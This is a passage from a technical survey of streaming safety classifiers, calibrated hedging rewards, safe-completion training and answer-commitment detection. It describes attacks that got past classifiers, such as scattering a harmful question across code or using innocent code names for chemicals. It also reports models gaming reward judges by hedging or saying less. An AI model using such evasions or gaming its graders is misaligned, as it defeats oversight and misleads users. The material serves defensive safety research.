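**Marking the onset.** Here the target is 0 until the response becomes unsafe and 1 from then on. The best-known example is Qwen3Guard-Stream, introduced in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). According to *HaloGuard 2.0*, Qwen's developers sampled continuations from every prefix of an unsafe response, found the earliest prefix whose continuations were mostly unsafe, and had a language model confirm the choice, so the onset label starts from a forecast. In the example, "Here are five reviews:" would already be a candidate because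 72% of its continuations are unsafe, and the language model would have to decide whether the text is unsafe yet.

HaloGuard's developers avoided this estimate in part of their data by generating the safe beginning and the harmful continuation separately, so they knew exactly where the harm began. In training, they also gave tokens within 16 positions of that point three to five times the usual weight. But labels based on where the harm begins differ from labels copied from the whole response only if the response starts out safe. In their first training set, 97.8% of the unsafe responses were harmful from the first token, and the classifier trained on it mostly judged the prompt.

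*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, April 2026) describes StreamGuard, which forecasts from a partial response how harmful the complete response will be. Its target for each prefix is the average harm score of 16 rollouts, except at the last position, where the target is the response's actual label. Two Llama 3 models and two Qwen2.5 models generate four rollouts each, and a version of Qwen3Guard that reads complete responses scores them. Labelling every position this way would take a lot of compute, but the researchers found that labelling only about one token in eight caused almost no loss of accuracy.

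The target is the expected harm when those four models continue the text, which may differ from the expected harm when the model that the classifier will guard continues it. In one test, the classifier missed 7.8% of the harmful responses when all the rollouts came from a small Qwen model, compared with 4.6% when they came from a small Llama model and 4.9% with the mixture of four.

Kavumba and colleagues also tried using the worst of the 16 scores instead of their average. Misses fell from 4.9% to 3.8%, but false alarms on harmless responses to suspicious-sounding prompts rose from 4.5% to 6.8%. This may be because a neutral opening such as "I" again gets a target close to 1. If 30% of its continuations are harmful, the chance that at least one of 16 is harmful is 1 − 0.7¹⁶, or 99.7%.

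A forecast can stop a response before any harm appears, but it can also cut off a late refusal. With a threshold of 0.5, a perfect forecaster would stop the example at "Here are five reviews:". Of every 100 such responses, 28 would have ended acceptably, about nine of them because the model would have gone on to refuse. A classifier trained on onsets would wait for the first fake review, which leaves the model time to refuse but shows the user some content that should have been withheld. That may be acceptable for fake reviews but probably isn't for weapons instructions.

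Two other systems look for a middle way. ADTGuard begins with copied labels and gradually replaces them with targets based on its own scores from the previous pass through the data. For a harmful response, the target at position t is

β + (1 − β) × cₜ,

where cₜ is the share of the score's total rise that has happened by position t, and β shrinks over the course of training. With β = 0.5, a position reached after 20% of the rise gets a target of 0.6. This needs no new labels, but it could preserve an early mistake. If the score does all its rising at the first token because the prompt looks dangerous, cₜ is 1 everywhere and the targets remain copied labels. *PGuard* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, describes a classifier that learns from labelled segments of text, with targets only near the end of each segment. An opening word then usually has no target at all.

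### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, published in January 2025, were meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their "constitution" is a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which a language model used to generate training examples. The developers then translated, paraphrased and disguised these examples. One classifier checked the prompt, and another checked the response as it was being written.

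Sharma and colleagues adapted the copied-label target because stopping a response is final. Late in training, they used the highest score so far as the prediction at each position. Scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3 become 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, so a brief spike in a harmless response adds to the loss at every later position. Training this way from the start can be unstable because only the highest-scoring position receives a learning signal, so they began with the ordinary scores and moved to the running maximum over the first three quarters of training.

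In automated tests with questions about chemical weapons, the classifiers cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to under 5%. They raised the share of refused conversations on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. About 183 people had attacked an earlier prototype for an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none of them got reasonably detailed answers to all ten target questions with one method. But that prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to deploy.

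### Using the model's own activity

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) presents the next version and begins with two kinds of attack that had got through. Some attackers scattered a harmful question across a piece of code and had the model reassemble it. Others had the model use innocent names for dangerous chemicals, such as "food flavorings", which a classifier couldn't decode from the response alone. An *exchange classifier*, which reads the response together with the prompt, made both attacks harder but used 50% more computation than the old pair of classifiers.

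To reduce the cost, the developers added a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the guarded model's internal activity at each token:

z = W · activity + b,

where W and b are learned and σ(z) is the probability of harm. The model has already computed this activity in order to write the token, so the probe adds almost nothing. By the paper's estimate, a probe on all the layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while running a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion.

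The probe's raw score, z, jumps around from token to token, so training averages it over the last 16 tokens. If 15 tokens score −3 and one scores +20, the average is −1.6 and the probability of harm is 17%. Without averaging, that one token would raise the probability to almost 100% and end the response. In use, the software replaces the 16-token window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

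The loss also depends on how strongly the probe suspects harm. Each position's share of the loss is

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ), summed over all positions s,

where z̄ is the averaged score and τ, which the developers set to 1, controls how unequal the shares are. Suppose a harmful response has an innocent opening with an average score of −3 and a later passage with +3. Each position in the passage counts e⁶, or about 400, times as much as one in the opening. The copied label still marks the opening as harmful, but the probe pays very little for scoring it as harmless.

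In a harmless response, the same weighting puts nearly all the loss on any position where the probe assigns a high probability of harm. This suits a streaming classifier, since a single false alarm would cut off a good answer. Because the weights always sum to 1, a harmful response that the probe misses entirely still produces a full-sized loss, concentrated where the probe's harm score is highest.

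On about 7,000 recorded attack attempts, the best probe nearly matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The two made different mistakes, so combining them worked better than either alone. In the final system, the probe runs on all traffic and sends the most suspicious 5.5% to the Haiku-based classifier. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's z plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

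The table compares this system with its predecessors. A serious breach is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Computation, first system = 100 | Serious breaches found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
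| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and clear, but the gain in security over the first system is less certain because the last row is based on a single breach. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 breaches on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The new refusal rate of 0.05% is a much smaller improvement over the 0.073% from Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design than over the 0.38% from 2025, which they also use as a comparison. The rate of false refusals may be lower than 0.05%, since that figure includes any requests that the system was right to block.

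### Two alarms in a row

A classifier that scores every token has many chances to make a mistake. If each token of a harmless 400-token response had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 33% of such responses would be cut off. Qwen3Guard-Stream therefore requires two consecutive alarms, and StreamGuard's tests use the same rule. If errors were independent, this rule would reduce the 33% to about 0.04%. Real errors are not independent, because neighbouring prefixes differ by one token and tend to get similar scores, so the benefit in practice must be much smaller.

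The rule delays a stop by a token and can't catch a one-token harmful answer. HaloGuard 2.0 deals with this by firing on either a single score of at least 0.975 or two consecutive scores of at least 0.70. Its developers warn that rules based on long runs or averages can look good on benchmarks, where most harmful responses are long, while missing short ones. Their version for 17 languages requires three high scores in a row, so it can also miss short harmful responses.

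*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adds a slower second check to a token-level classifier. When the classifier flags a response, another version of the same model predicts how the response will continue, reasons about the whole and classifies it separately. The software stops the response only if both checks flag it. A passage about preventing overdoses, for instance, can continue even if the word "overdose" triggers the first check. On four sets of sensitive but harmless requests, FreoStream's average rate of wrongful blocking was 7.2%, compared with 28.4% for the small Qwen3Guard-Stream model it was built from.

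The success rate of disguised attacks also fell, from 17.2% to 12.5%, but that came from additional training of the token-level classifier, which brought the rate to 12.0% without the second opinion. The model keeps writing while the second opinion runs, so harmful text can continue to appear until the result arrives unless the software holds it back.

### Open classifiers in late 2026

Anthropic's classifiers are private, but anyone can download Qwen3Guard-Stream and HaloGuard 2.0. Qwen3Guard sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe. Its developers trained stricter and more lenient classifiers, then marked examples as controversial where the classifiers disagreed. An application can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

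The usual measure of overall detection is F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct (precision) with the share of harmful responses caught (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The table gives average F1, out of 100, on the same six English test sets, with the Qwen models in strict mode.

| Classifier | Parameters | When it judges | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 4 billion | At every token | 81.0 |
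| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 8 billion | At every token | 80.4 |
| StreamGuard | 8 billion | At every token | 81.9 |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | 0.8 billion | At every token | 83.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 billion | After the whole response | 83.6 |

Judging text as it appears seems to lower accuracy by only a few points. The table is weak evidence about which training target is best, because the systems also differ in their underlying models and training data. StreamGuard scores less than a point higher than the better Qwen streaming model, and Kavumba and colleagues didn't train a version of their model on copied or onset labels for comparison.

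HaloGuard's score is impressive for such a small model but probably overstates its ability. The first version, which mostly judged the prompt, scored 72.8. The developers then collected its errors, including those on these six test sets, and generated about 106,000 new training responses targeting similar mistakes. They paired each safe response with an unsafe one to the same prompt. They screened out copies of the test items, but the other classifiers' training wasn't guided by errors on these tests. Across all six sets, HaloGuard 2.0 still raises false alarms on 14.3% of safe responses and misses 19.5% of harmful ones. Its false-alarm rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%, because the test sets contain a much larger share of borderline cases than ordinary traffic does.

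PGuard, also from November 2026, reads the guarded model's activity, as Anthropic's probe does. It learns which layers to rely on at each token, and most versions also carry forward a summary of earlier tokens. Each category of harm has its own threshold. To save time, it can calculate a score only once every ten tokens while still updating the summary at every token. PGuard slowed text generation by 0.8% to 2.3% on a model with 122 billion parameters.

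On a different collection of eight test sets, its best version had an F1 of 86.0, compared with 83.0 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream. It also blocked more harmless text, stopping 4.4% of responses on two test sets of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, compared with 0.45% for the Qwen model. On samples of everyday traffic, it blocked 2.5% and the Qwen model blocked 1.0%. An application with few harmful requests might be better off with the Qwen model, despite its lower F1.

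Having a separate reasoning model review PGuard's alarms reduces the number of false ones. On a collection of ordinary instructions, PGuard flagged 0.215% of responses, and only 0.056% remained blocked after review. The reviewer can't correct PGuard's misses, though, because it only receives flagged responses.

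## When models add caveats and when they settle on an answer

A model can give a hedged answer instead of withholding one. Whether training teaches it to hedge depends on the scores for right, wrong and hedged answers.

### When a hedge pays

Suppose a plain answer scores 1 if it is right and −c if it is wrong, and a hedged answer scores h in both cases. If the chance of being right is p, a plain answer has an expected score of

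p − c(1 − p) = p(1 + c) − c.

This is more than h only when

p > (h + c) / (1 + c).

The table shows how confident the model must be before a plain answer is the better choice.

| Score for a hedge | No penalty for errors (c = 0) | c = 1 | c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0 | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| h = 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 84% |
| h = 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 90% |

Grading that doesn't penalise errors therefore favours answering without caveats. The usual 1-or-0 reward in mathematics training belongs in the top left cell of the table, where any guess scores at least as well as admitting doubt.

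With p = 0.5, c = 1 and h = 0.2, a plain opening has a value of 0 and a hedged one has a value of 0.2. If the model chooses each half the time, the expected value before it chooses is 0.1, so the hedge has an advantage of +0.1. If c is 0 instead, the plain opening has a value of 0.5 and the hedge's advantage becomes −0.15.

Many graders also look at whether a hedged answer was right. If it scores a when right and −b when wrong, a plain answer is better when

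p / (1 − p) > (c − b) / (1 − a).

With c = 1, a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, the model should hedge unless it is more than 71% sure. But if a judge gives full marks to hedged answers that are right (a = 1) and is lenient with those that are wrong, the model should hedge whenever it has any doubt.

A model can use these thresholds only if it can tell its stronger answers from its weaker ones. Suppose it is 90% likely to be right on half of its questions and 30% likely on the rest, with c = 1 and h = 0.2. Answering everything plainly earns 0.2 on average, and so does hedging everything. Answering the first half plainly and hedging the second earns 0.5.

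### What hedges convey without special training

In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) measured how well models' hedges match their accuracy. They collected human ratings, from 0 to 100, of how confident hedged sentences sound, then trained a small network to predict these ratings. On new sentences, the network's typical error was about 7 points, about half that of GPT-5 when asked directly.

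The table shows results on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Calibration error is the average gap between expressed confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. AUROC here measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, counting a refusal as zero confidence.

| Model | Calibration error: no instruction | Told to hedge when unsure | AUROC: no instruction | Told to hedge when unsure |
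|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.70 |

Without instructions, the two open models sounded about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. GPT-5-mini did better, but its AUROC was only 0.54 on an easier set of questions. A simple instruction helped all three models, so they had some information about their own accuracy that they didn't normally express. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

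### Training confidence within long answers

One number for a whole answer is of little use if the first sentence is certain and the fourth is a guess. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LOVEC*, trained models to add a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. A fact-checking model with access to evidence then grades each sentence. If f is that grade and q is the stated confidence, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the reward for the sentence depends on

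f log q + (1 − f) log(1 − q),

and the reward for the answer averages this over its sentences.

The formula rewards honesty because the average reward is highest when the stated probability matches the sentence's actual chance of being true. If that chance is 70%, the average reward is −0.61 for stating 0.7, −0.76 for 0.9 and −0.69 for 0.5. If the reward instead fell in proportion to the gap between f and q, claiming certainty would get the highest average reward for the same sentence.

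However, the formula doesn't reward truth. A sentence that is 99% likely to be false and has a stated confidence of 0.01 earns as much as one that is 99% likely to be true and has a stated confidence of 0.99. Zhang and colleagues chose not to penalise false statements themselves, so that the model would flag them with low confidence scores. They added smaller rewards for informativeness and correct formatting to maintain text quality.

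They trained one version with GRPO and another with DPO. For DPO, they made two copies of an answer the model had already written. The preferred copy used the fact-checker's grades as its confidence scores, and the rejected copy used random wrong scores. Both copies contain the same sentences, so the first sentence's contributions to the DPO loss cancel out. Later sentences nearly cancel, since only the scores before them differ. Most of the training signal therefore falls on the confidence scores, even without a critic to direct it there.

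In tests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-It on three sets of questions that need long answers, the trained models were better calibrated than earlier methods. They were also about 20 times faster than methods that compare several sampled answers.

A model's stated confidence can also be compared with how consistently it gives the same answer, rather than with the facts. If a model names the same wrong birthplace every time, a confident tone faithfully reflects that consistency even though the answer is wrong. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models mainly for this kind of faithfulness, but also rewarded accuracy and factual calibration.

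As in LoVeC, the model gives each sentence a score. The researchers estimate its real confidence from how consistently other samples agree, then calculate the share of sentences where the two are close. They also ask the model to predict that share. The accuracy of the prediction is

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)².

When a response is more faithful than the average for its group, the software multiplies the faithfulness part of its GRPO advantage by 1 + Z, where Z is higher when the model predicts its own faithfulness more accurately. Suppose 80% of a response's scores are faithful. If the model predicts 70%, the multiplier is 1.99, and if it predicts 20%, the multiplier is 1.64, so even a poor prediction gets most of the bonus. Some of the benefit could come from giving good responses nearly double weight, which a constant multiplier would also do.

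Liu and colleagues report improvements of up to 63% over the same training without this feedback, with no loss of accuracy. A separate language model chooses the hedging words, using the scores to rewrite each sentence of the finished response with a suitable phrase, such as "probably". The researchers kept this step out of the training because reinforcement learning tends to settle on a few stock phrases, and measures of faithfulness don't penalise repetition. Developers can also change the style of the hedges without retraining the model.

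### Hedging to satisfy a judge

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a method for training models to write detailed image captions, which includes several defences against unnecessary hedging. A judge can mark "three chairs" right or wrong, but "perhaps two or three chairs" is hard to mark wrong. If the judge counts only false claims, it gives the hedged phrase full marks, so hedging is the best choice however confident the model is.

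The method compares each caption with a reference caption. A judge model lists the differences, checks each one against the image, and records errors by type and severity. It counts a hedge as an error if the image supports a definite claim. After calculating the reward R, the software applies a further penalty:

R × exp( −k × max(0, number of vague phrases − free quota) ).

The quota grows with the caption's length, so occasional doubt isn't penalized. If k were 0.1, five phrases above the quota would reduce the reward by 39%. Captions in which the judge finds no differences get a neutral reward, because otherwise a short, noncommittal caption could earn the maximum by leaving the judge nothing to compare.

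The developers describe hedging as a common way to exploit the reward. The penalty reflects that judgement, but it doesn't measure how often models hedge for this reason. There is more direct evidence of a related behaviour, in which the model learned to avoid mistakes by saying less. When the developers instead used a judge that gave each caption a single overall score, false claims fell quickly, but captions became much shorter and left out more important facts. The problem was worst when the judge had no reference caption. A lenient score for vagueness would encourage the same kind of caution.

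### Partial help instead of refusal

Safety training used to teach OpenAI's models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the apparent intent of the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how fragile this approach was. o3 gave full specifications for a circuit to ignite fireworks when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused in one sentence when the same request was worded more suspiciously.

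Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, scores what the model provides instead. The reward is

r = helpfulness × safety,

with both between 0 and 1. Serious violations of the safety policy get a safety score of 0, and borderline ones get something in between. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation of why the model declined or a safer alternative. For the fireworks request, GPT-5 declined to give the specifications, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

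Suppose a detailed answer has a helpfulness of 0.9, a general one 0.6 and a bare refusal 0.1. If the detailed answer is a serious violation, the general one has the highest reward, 0.6. The bare refusal gets 0.1, barely more than the violation's 0. If the model isn't sure whether the detailed answer breaks the policy, that answer's expected reward is 0.9 times the chance that it is safe, which is more than 0.6 whenever that chance exceeds two thirds. Because the reward never falls below 0, the model can gain by accepting a one-in-four risk of a serious violation, just as a model with c = 0 gains by guessing. Subtracting 1 for a serious violation would raise the required chance of safety to 84%.

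The product rule could also shift some of the training signal from the opening words to later tokens. If training rewards only a correct refusal, the words "I can't help with" nearly determine the score. Under the product rule, a response that opens with those words can earn a reward of 0.1 or 0.6, depending on the help that follows. This is a prediction, because Yuan and colleagues don't report how their training changed the model at each position.

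To isolate the effect of the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one with refusal training and one with safe completions. Human reviewers then compared the two models' responses to requests related to illegal behaviour, and also compared o3's responses with GPT-5 Thinking's. A win means reviewers found that model's response more helpful, and ties are left out.

| Model | Responses judged safe | Helpfulness wins |
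|---|---|---|
| Matched model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Matched model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The matched pair is better evidence than the comparison of GPT-5 with o3, because those two models also differ in design, data and general ability. On about 9,000 requests from ChatGPT users, an automatic grader rated the matched safe-completion model safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on the rest. Its helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Much of that increase may come from explanations and alternatives, because a bare refusal scores 1 by definition. The model was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal acts, though the researchers think the extra failures were probably minor.

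GPT-5 Thinking's failures were less serious than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. According to OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, the company used the method for both the reasoning and chat versions of GPT-5.

Later tests suggest that skill at safe completion doesn't transfer easily to other settings. On requests that combine images and text, *DUAL-Bench* (2025) found that GPT-5 models gave safe completions more often than other models, but still only 7.9% of the time on average. The smallest, GPT-5-Nano, had the highest rate at 12.9%, but small changes to the input also disrupted its behaviour most easily. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) measures safe completion on sets of dual-use prompts, and *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the decision to refuse but steers the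 refusal towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

### Which methods use values

None of these four rewards is an estimate of the value of a prefix. Each one grades finished text.

| Method | What the reward grades | How credit reaches the hedge |
|---|---|---|
| LoVeC with GRPO | Every sentence and its score, averaged over the finished answer | Every token gets the same credit |
| LoVeC with DPO | Two finished answers with different scores | Mostly through the confidence scores |
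| Metacognitive feedback | The finished answer and the model's prediction about it | Every token gets the same credit, and another model adds the hedges later |
| ClaimDiff-RL | The finished caption | Every token gets the same credit |
| Safe completions | The final response, not the reasoning before it | The published account covers the reward, not how training divides it |

LoVeC scores and value estimates are both produced partway through an answer, but a LoVeC score predicts whether the sentence just written is true, while a value estimate predicts the grade of the whole answer. A critic could in principle assign credit to each LoVeC score separately, which would matter most in long answers with many claims.

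### Tracking a preference before the answer appears

Hedging is most useful while the answer is still uncertain, so it matters when a model settles on one. The method in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* applies when the possible answers form a short list, such as yes and no. At every position in a response, it calculates how likely the model would be to continue immediately with each answer, then takes the difference:

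δ = log P(yes | prefix) − log P(no | prefix).

If several phrases express the same answer, the method first adds their probabilities. A δ of 2 means that yes is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as no, so yes gets 88% of their combined probability. Both could still be extremely unlikely as the next words, for instance in the middle of a calculation.

The researchers define the commitment time as the first position where the preferred answer matches the eventual one, |δ| is at least 2, and the preference doesn't change again before the answer appears. The lead is the number of tokens from that position to the first point where software can read the answer. They tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct on simple arithmetic questions that required a few lines of working before the verdict.

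| Question | Answer appears at token | Average lead, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sum of four numbers even? | 43 | 17 |
| The same, with a reworded prompt | 54 | 20 |
| The same, answered "affirmative" or "negative" | 41 | 17 |
| Is one sum greater than another? | 37 | 31 |

In the last task, the preference usually stabilized within the first few tokens. The model was right only 84% of the time, and in eight of its wrong responses it had settled on the wrong answer an average of 19 tokens before stating it. The signal therefore tracks the answer the model will give, whether or not that answer is correct.

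This kind of commitment differs from the one defined earlier, because δ measures what the model would answer if it had to answer now, while rollouts let it finish its reasoning first. Rollouts would have been uninformative in this experiment, since under greedy decoding every continuation would have repeated the original response. The definition also requires the whole response, because the preference could still change before the end. Rules that use only the text so far could also predict final answers, but they measure something slightly different. Altering the model's internal activity to change δ didn't reliably change the written answer.

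### Settling on one of several right answers

*Many Solutions, One Answer* (Hou and Tang, 2026) used rollouts to study commitment in logic puzzles with several correct solutions. On puzzles with six solutions, the most common one made up 58% to 72% of a model's valid answers, compared with about 26% if the model had chosen at random. The models could still find the rarer solutions, since when extra clues ruled out every solution but one, they found it 95% to 100% of the time on average.

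To see when a response settled on its solution, the researchers took one valid response to each of 24 puzzles per model and cut the reasoning at every tenth of its length. From each cut they sampled 16 continuations and counted how many reached the original solution. The table shows how far through the reasoning the median share first reached 90% (at least 15 of the 16 continuations). The last column shows how much the share rose around where the model first tried out a guess, such as "Suppose E4 = V2".

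| Model | Puzzles with four solutions | Puzzles with six solutions | Rise around the first guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 50% | 70% | 18 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80% | 80% | 11 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40% | 70% | 44 points |

These models settled on an answer gradually and often late, with a jump when they made a first guess, rather than simply starting their reasoning with a favourite. When the models had to answer immediately, their share of valid answers fell by 57 to 86 percentage points, although they also had very little room to write. The analysis was exploratory, and with 12 puzzles in each cell of the first two columns, differences between models could easily be due to chance.

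The puzzles also show that commitment depends on the outcome being measured. Nearly every ending is valid, so a critic trained on correctness would give a high value throughout most of these responses and would not detect when the model settles on one solution. Similarly, a critic that scores only harm could give a steady value while the model settles on whether to add a caveat.

### Why early agreement misleads

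Reasoning models can generate thousands of tokens on a problem, so developers would like to stop them once the answer is settled. A common test interrupts the reasoning at intervals, asks for a final answer and stops when several answers in a row agree. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (Mo, Zhao and Geng, 2026) found that this agreement is a poor sign that the reasoning has finished.

Researchers saved complete solutions from two models on three mathematics tests and asked for an answer at many points in each, without changing the original reasoning. In half of the solutions, the answers first agreed within the first tenth of the text. Across all solutions, the first agreed answer was right only 27.5% of the time, while the finished solutions were right 85.2% of the time. In one case, a model gave the same wrong answer, 37, ten times in a row before reaching the correct one, 46.

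The early answers seem to be mostly guesses that the model makes because it is asked for an answer. When the researchers asked for the answer at the same point using two different wordings, the replies differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning and 16% near the end. They also examined 134 cases in which a rule had stopped the reasoning on a wrong answer. In 57% of them the model hadn't yet settled on an answer, in 19% the format of the question had distorted the reply, and in only 25% the model had settled on the wrong answer.

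Requiring more answers to agree helps, but it uses up most of the savings.

| Answers that must agree | Stops on an answer the model later abandons | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 92% |
| 12 | 10.6% | 32% |
| 24 | 7.0% | 13% |
| 30 | 7.2% | 8% |

With 12 answers, the rule stopped 216 times on an answer that the model would have abandoned. In 155 of those cases the answer was wrong and the model would have corrected it, while in only 16 was the answer right and the model would have replaced it with a wrong one. Agreement between separately sampled solutions is better evidence, because the other solutions can outvote one that contains a mistake. Here every answer came from the same line of reasoning, so an early mistake could affect them all.

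Mo and colleagues tried 3,520 versions of the rule, and none met even the loosest of three standards they had set in advance for accuracy and savings. DEER, an existing method, met all three. It asks for a trial answer at natural breaks in the reasoning and checks the model's confidence in that answer. At the strictest standard, it saved 28% of the tokens and lost 0.3 points of accuracy. The choice of stopping points explains only part of the difference. Among rules that lost at most one point of accuracy, checking for agreement at fixed intervals saved 0.2% of tokens, while checking confidence at the same intervals saved 13.9%.

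The finite-answer method also measures which answer the model would give if it had to answer at that point. It counts a preference as settled only if it never changes again, which keeps researchers analysing a finished response from mistaking a temporary preference for a commitment. Someone watching an unfinished response can't check this. Rollouts are a better test of commitment because they let the model continue and correct itself. Yamaguchi and colleagues used them this way to find where refusals settle.

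### Estimates of success inside the model

DEER works because a model's confidence contains information about whether it will be right. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, looked for the same information in Qwen3-8B's internal activity, training linear classifiers to predict whether the model would solve a mathematics problem. After four tokens of reasoning, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.84, while the best prediction from text length and next-token uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.59 early in the reasoning.

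Much of that 0.84 could come from recognising hard problems. Half of the 1,500 problems were easy, and the model solved 85.1% of them, compared with 32.1% of the hard half. A predictor based only on which half a problem came from would have an AUROC of about 0.77. The classifier's AUROC was 0.77 within the easy half and 0.72 within the hard half, so it detected more than the split between them, though that may have been finer differences in difficulty. The model also used greedy decoding, so the prompt had already determined both the first four tokens and the outcome. The result therefore doesn't show that the assessment arises during the reasoning. Some problems may also have counted as failures only because the model reached the 512-token limit on responses.

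The value neurons that Xu and colleagues found are closer to a critic in the strict sense, because the team trained its small network to reduce temporal-difference errors throughout each response. The table shows how well different signals predicted success before a model wrote anything, averaged over four models and two tests.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Value neurons | 0.67 |
| Length of the question | 0.62 |
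| Linear classifier on all neurons in a layer | 0.60 |
| Confidence that the model states when asked | 0.52 |
| Probability of the next token | 0.48 |

The value neurons predicted success best overall, but only slightly better than the length of the question, and question length was the better predictor for one of the four models. The researchers also reported results for the number of neurons that worked best, which slightly favours their method. The estimates were more accurate by the end of a response, with an AUROC mostly above 0.8.

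Switching off these neurons sharply reduced accuracy in mathematics but hardly changed it on two tests of factual recall. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons are specific to reward. The difference may instead arise because long reasoning is easier to disrupt, since a mistake at any step can spoil the answer, while a factual question may need only a few words in reply.

They also trained a network to detect changes in value from one paragraph to the next, using rollouts as the target and training only on paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3. When this network chose the best of four possible next paragraphs, three models solved an average of 72.3% of the problems, compared with 66.1% when the choice was random and 67.3% when each model judged its own candidates. The models' activity therefore contains enough information about value to guide their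 reasoning, at least when a separate network reads it.

A model could use such an estimate to decide when to hedge, but the estimate would need to be close to the true chance of being right as well as rank answers correctly. Estimates that are all 30 percentage points too high could still have a perfect AUROC, but a model that hedges only below 60% would then answer plainly when its true chance of being right is 30%. The low score for stated confidence suggests that, in the models Xu and colleagues tested, stated confidence didn't fully reflect even the information the models had. Neither study tested whether models hedge more when the internal estimate is low.

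## Testing whether a token-level score changes at the right time

A token-level score can sort finished responses correctly and still change at the wrong places within them. The usual tests of streaming classifiers can't detect this, because an alarm anywhere in a harmful response counts as correct. A classifier that flagged every harmful response at its first token would appear perfect on these tests, even if the harmful content began much later.

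### Three standards of timing

When a token-level score should change depends on its purpose. A detector's score should change close to the onset, the first position at which the response contains the content the detector is meant to find. A forecaster predicts how the response will end, so its score may change before the onset if most continuations turn out badly. A critic's score should change wherever the chance of a good outcome changes, since training uses those changes to assign credit to individual tokens.

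In the fake-reviews example, the expected harm is 0.30 at the prompt, 0.72 after the model begins to comply, and 0.79 after it continues. The table compares three hypothetical scores that each jump once from near 0 to near 1.

| Where the score jumps | As a detector | As a forecaster with a threshold of 0.5 | As a training critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the response begins | Far too early | Too early, since 70% of responses end well | Gives no blame to the choice to comply |
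| At "Here are five reviews:" | Slightly early | On time | Right place, though the jump is too large |
| At the first fake review | On time | Late | Puts the blame on carrying on |

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, describe a streaming monitor that scores each token for harm. One response in their study explains that poaching is illegal and damaging, continues with "However", and then gives a guide to poaching. The researchers count the monitor's reaction to words like "However" as a success. It is one if the score is meant to forecast harm, because the word makes a harmful guide more likely, but it is a mistake if the score is meant to detect harm already in the text. At that point the response has said nothing harmful and could still go on to describe how communities protect their wildlife.

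### Tests that reward early alarms

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of harmful responses that a classifier flags within the first few sentences, and the average sentence at which it first raises an alarm. On the WildGuardTest test set, its sentence-level classifier flagged 83.5% of harmful responses in the first sentence, compared with 33.8% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. Its first alarm came at sentence 2.6 on average, compared with 13.2 for Qwen3Guard-Stream.

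Neither measure accounts for where the harm begins. Suppose it begins in the first sentence of one response and the sixth sentence of another. A perfect detector would raise its first alarm at sentence 3.5 on average. A classifier that flagged both responses immediately would average 1 and look better. Yu and colleagues also report false alarms on safe responses, which averaged 7.4%, but that figure excludes alarms that come too early in responses that later turn harmful.

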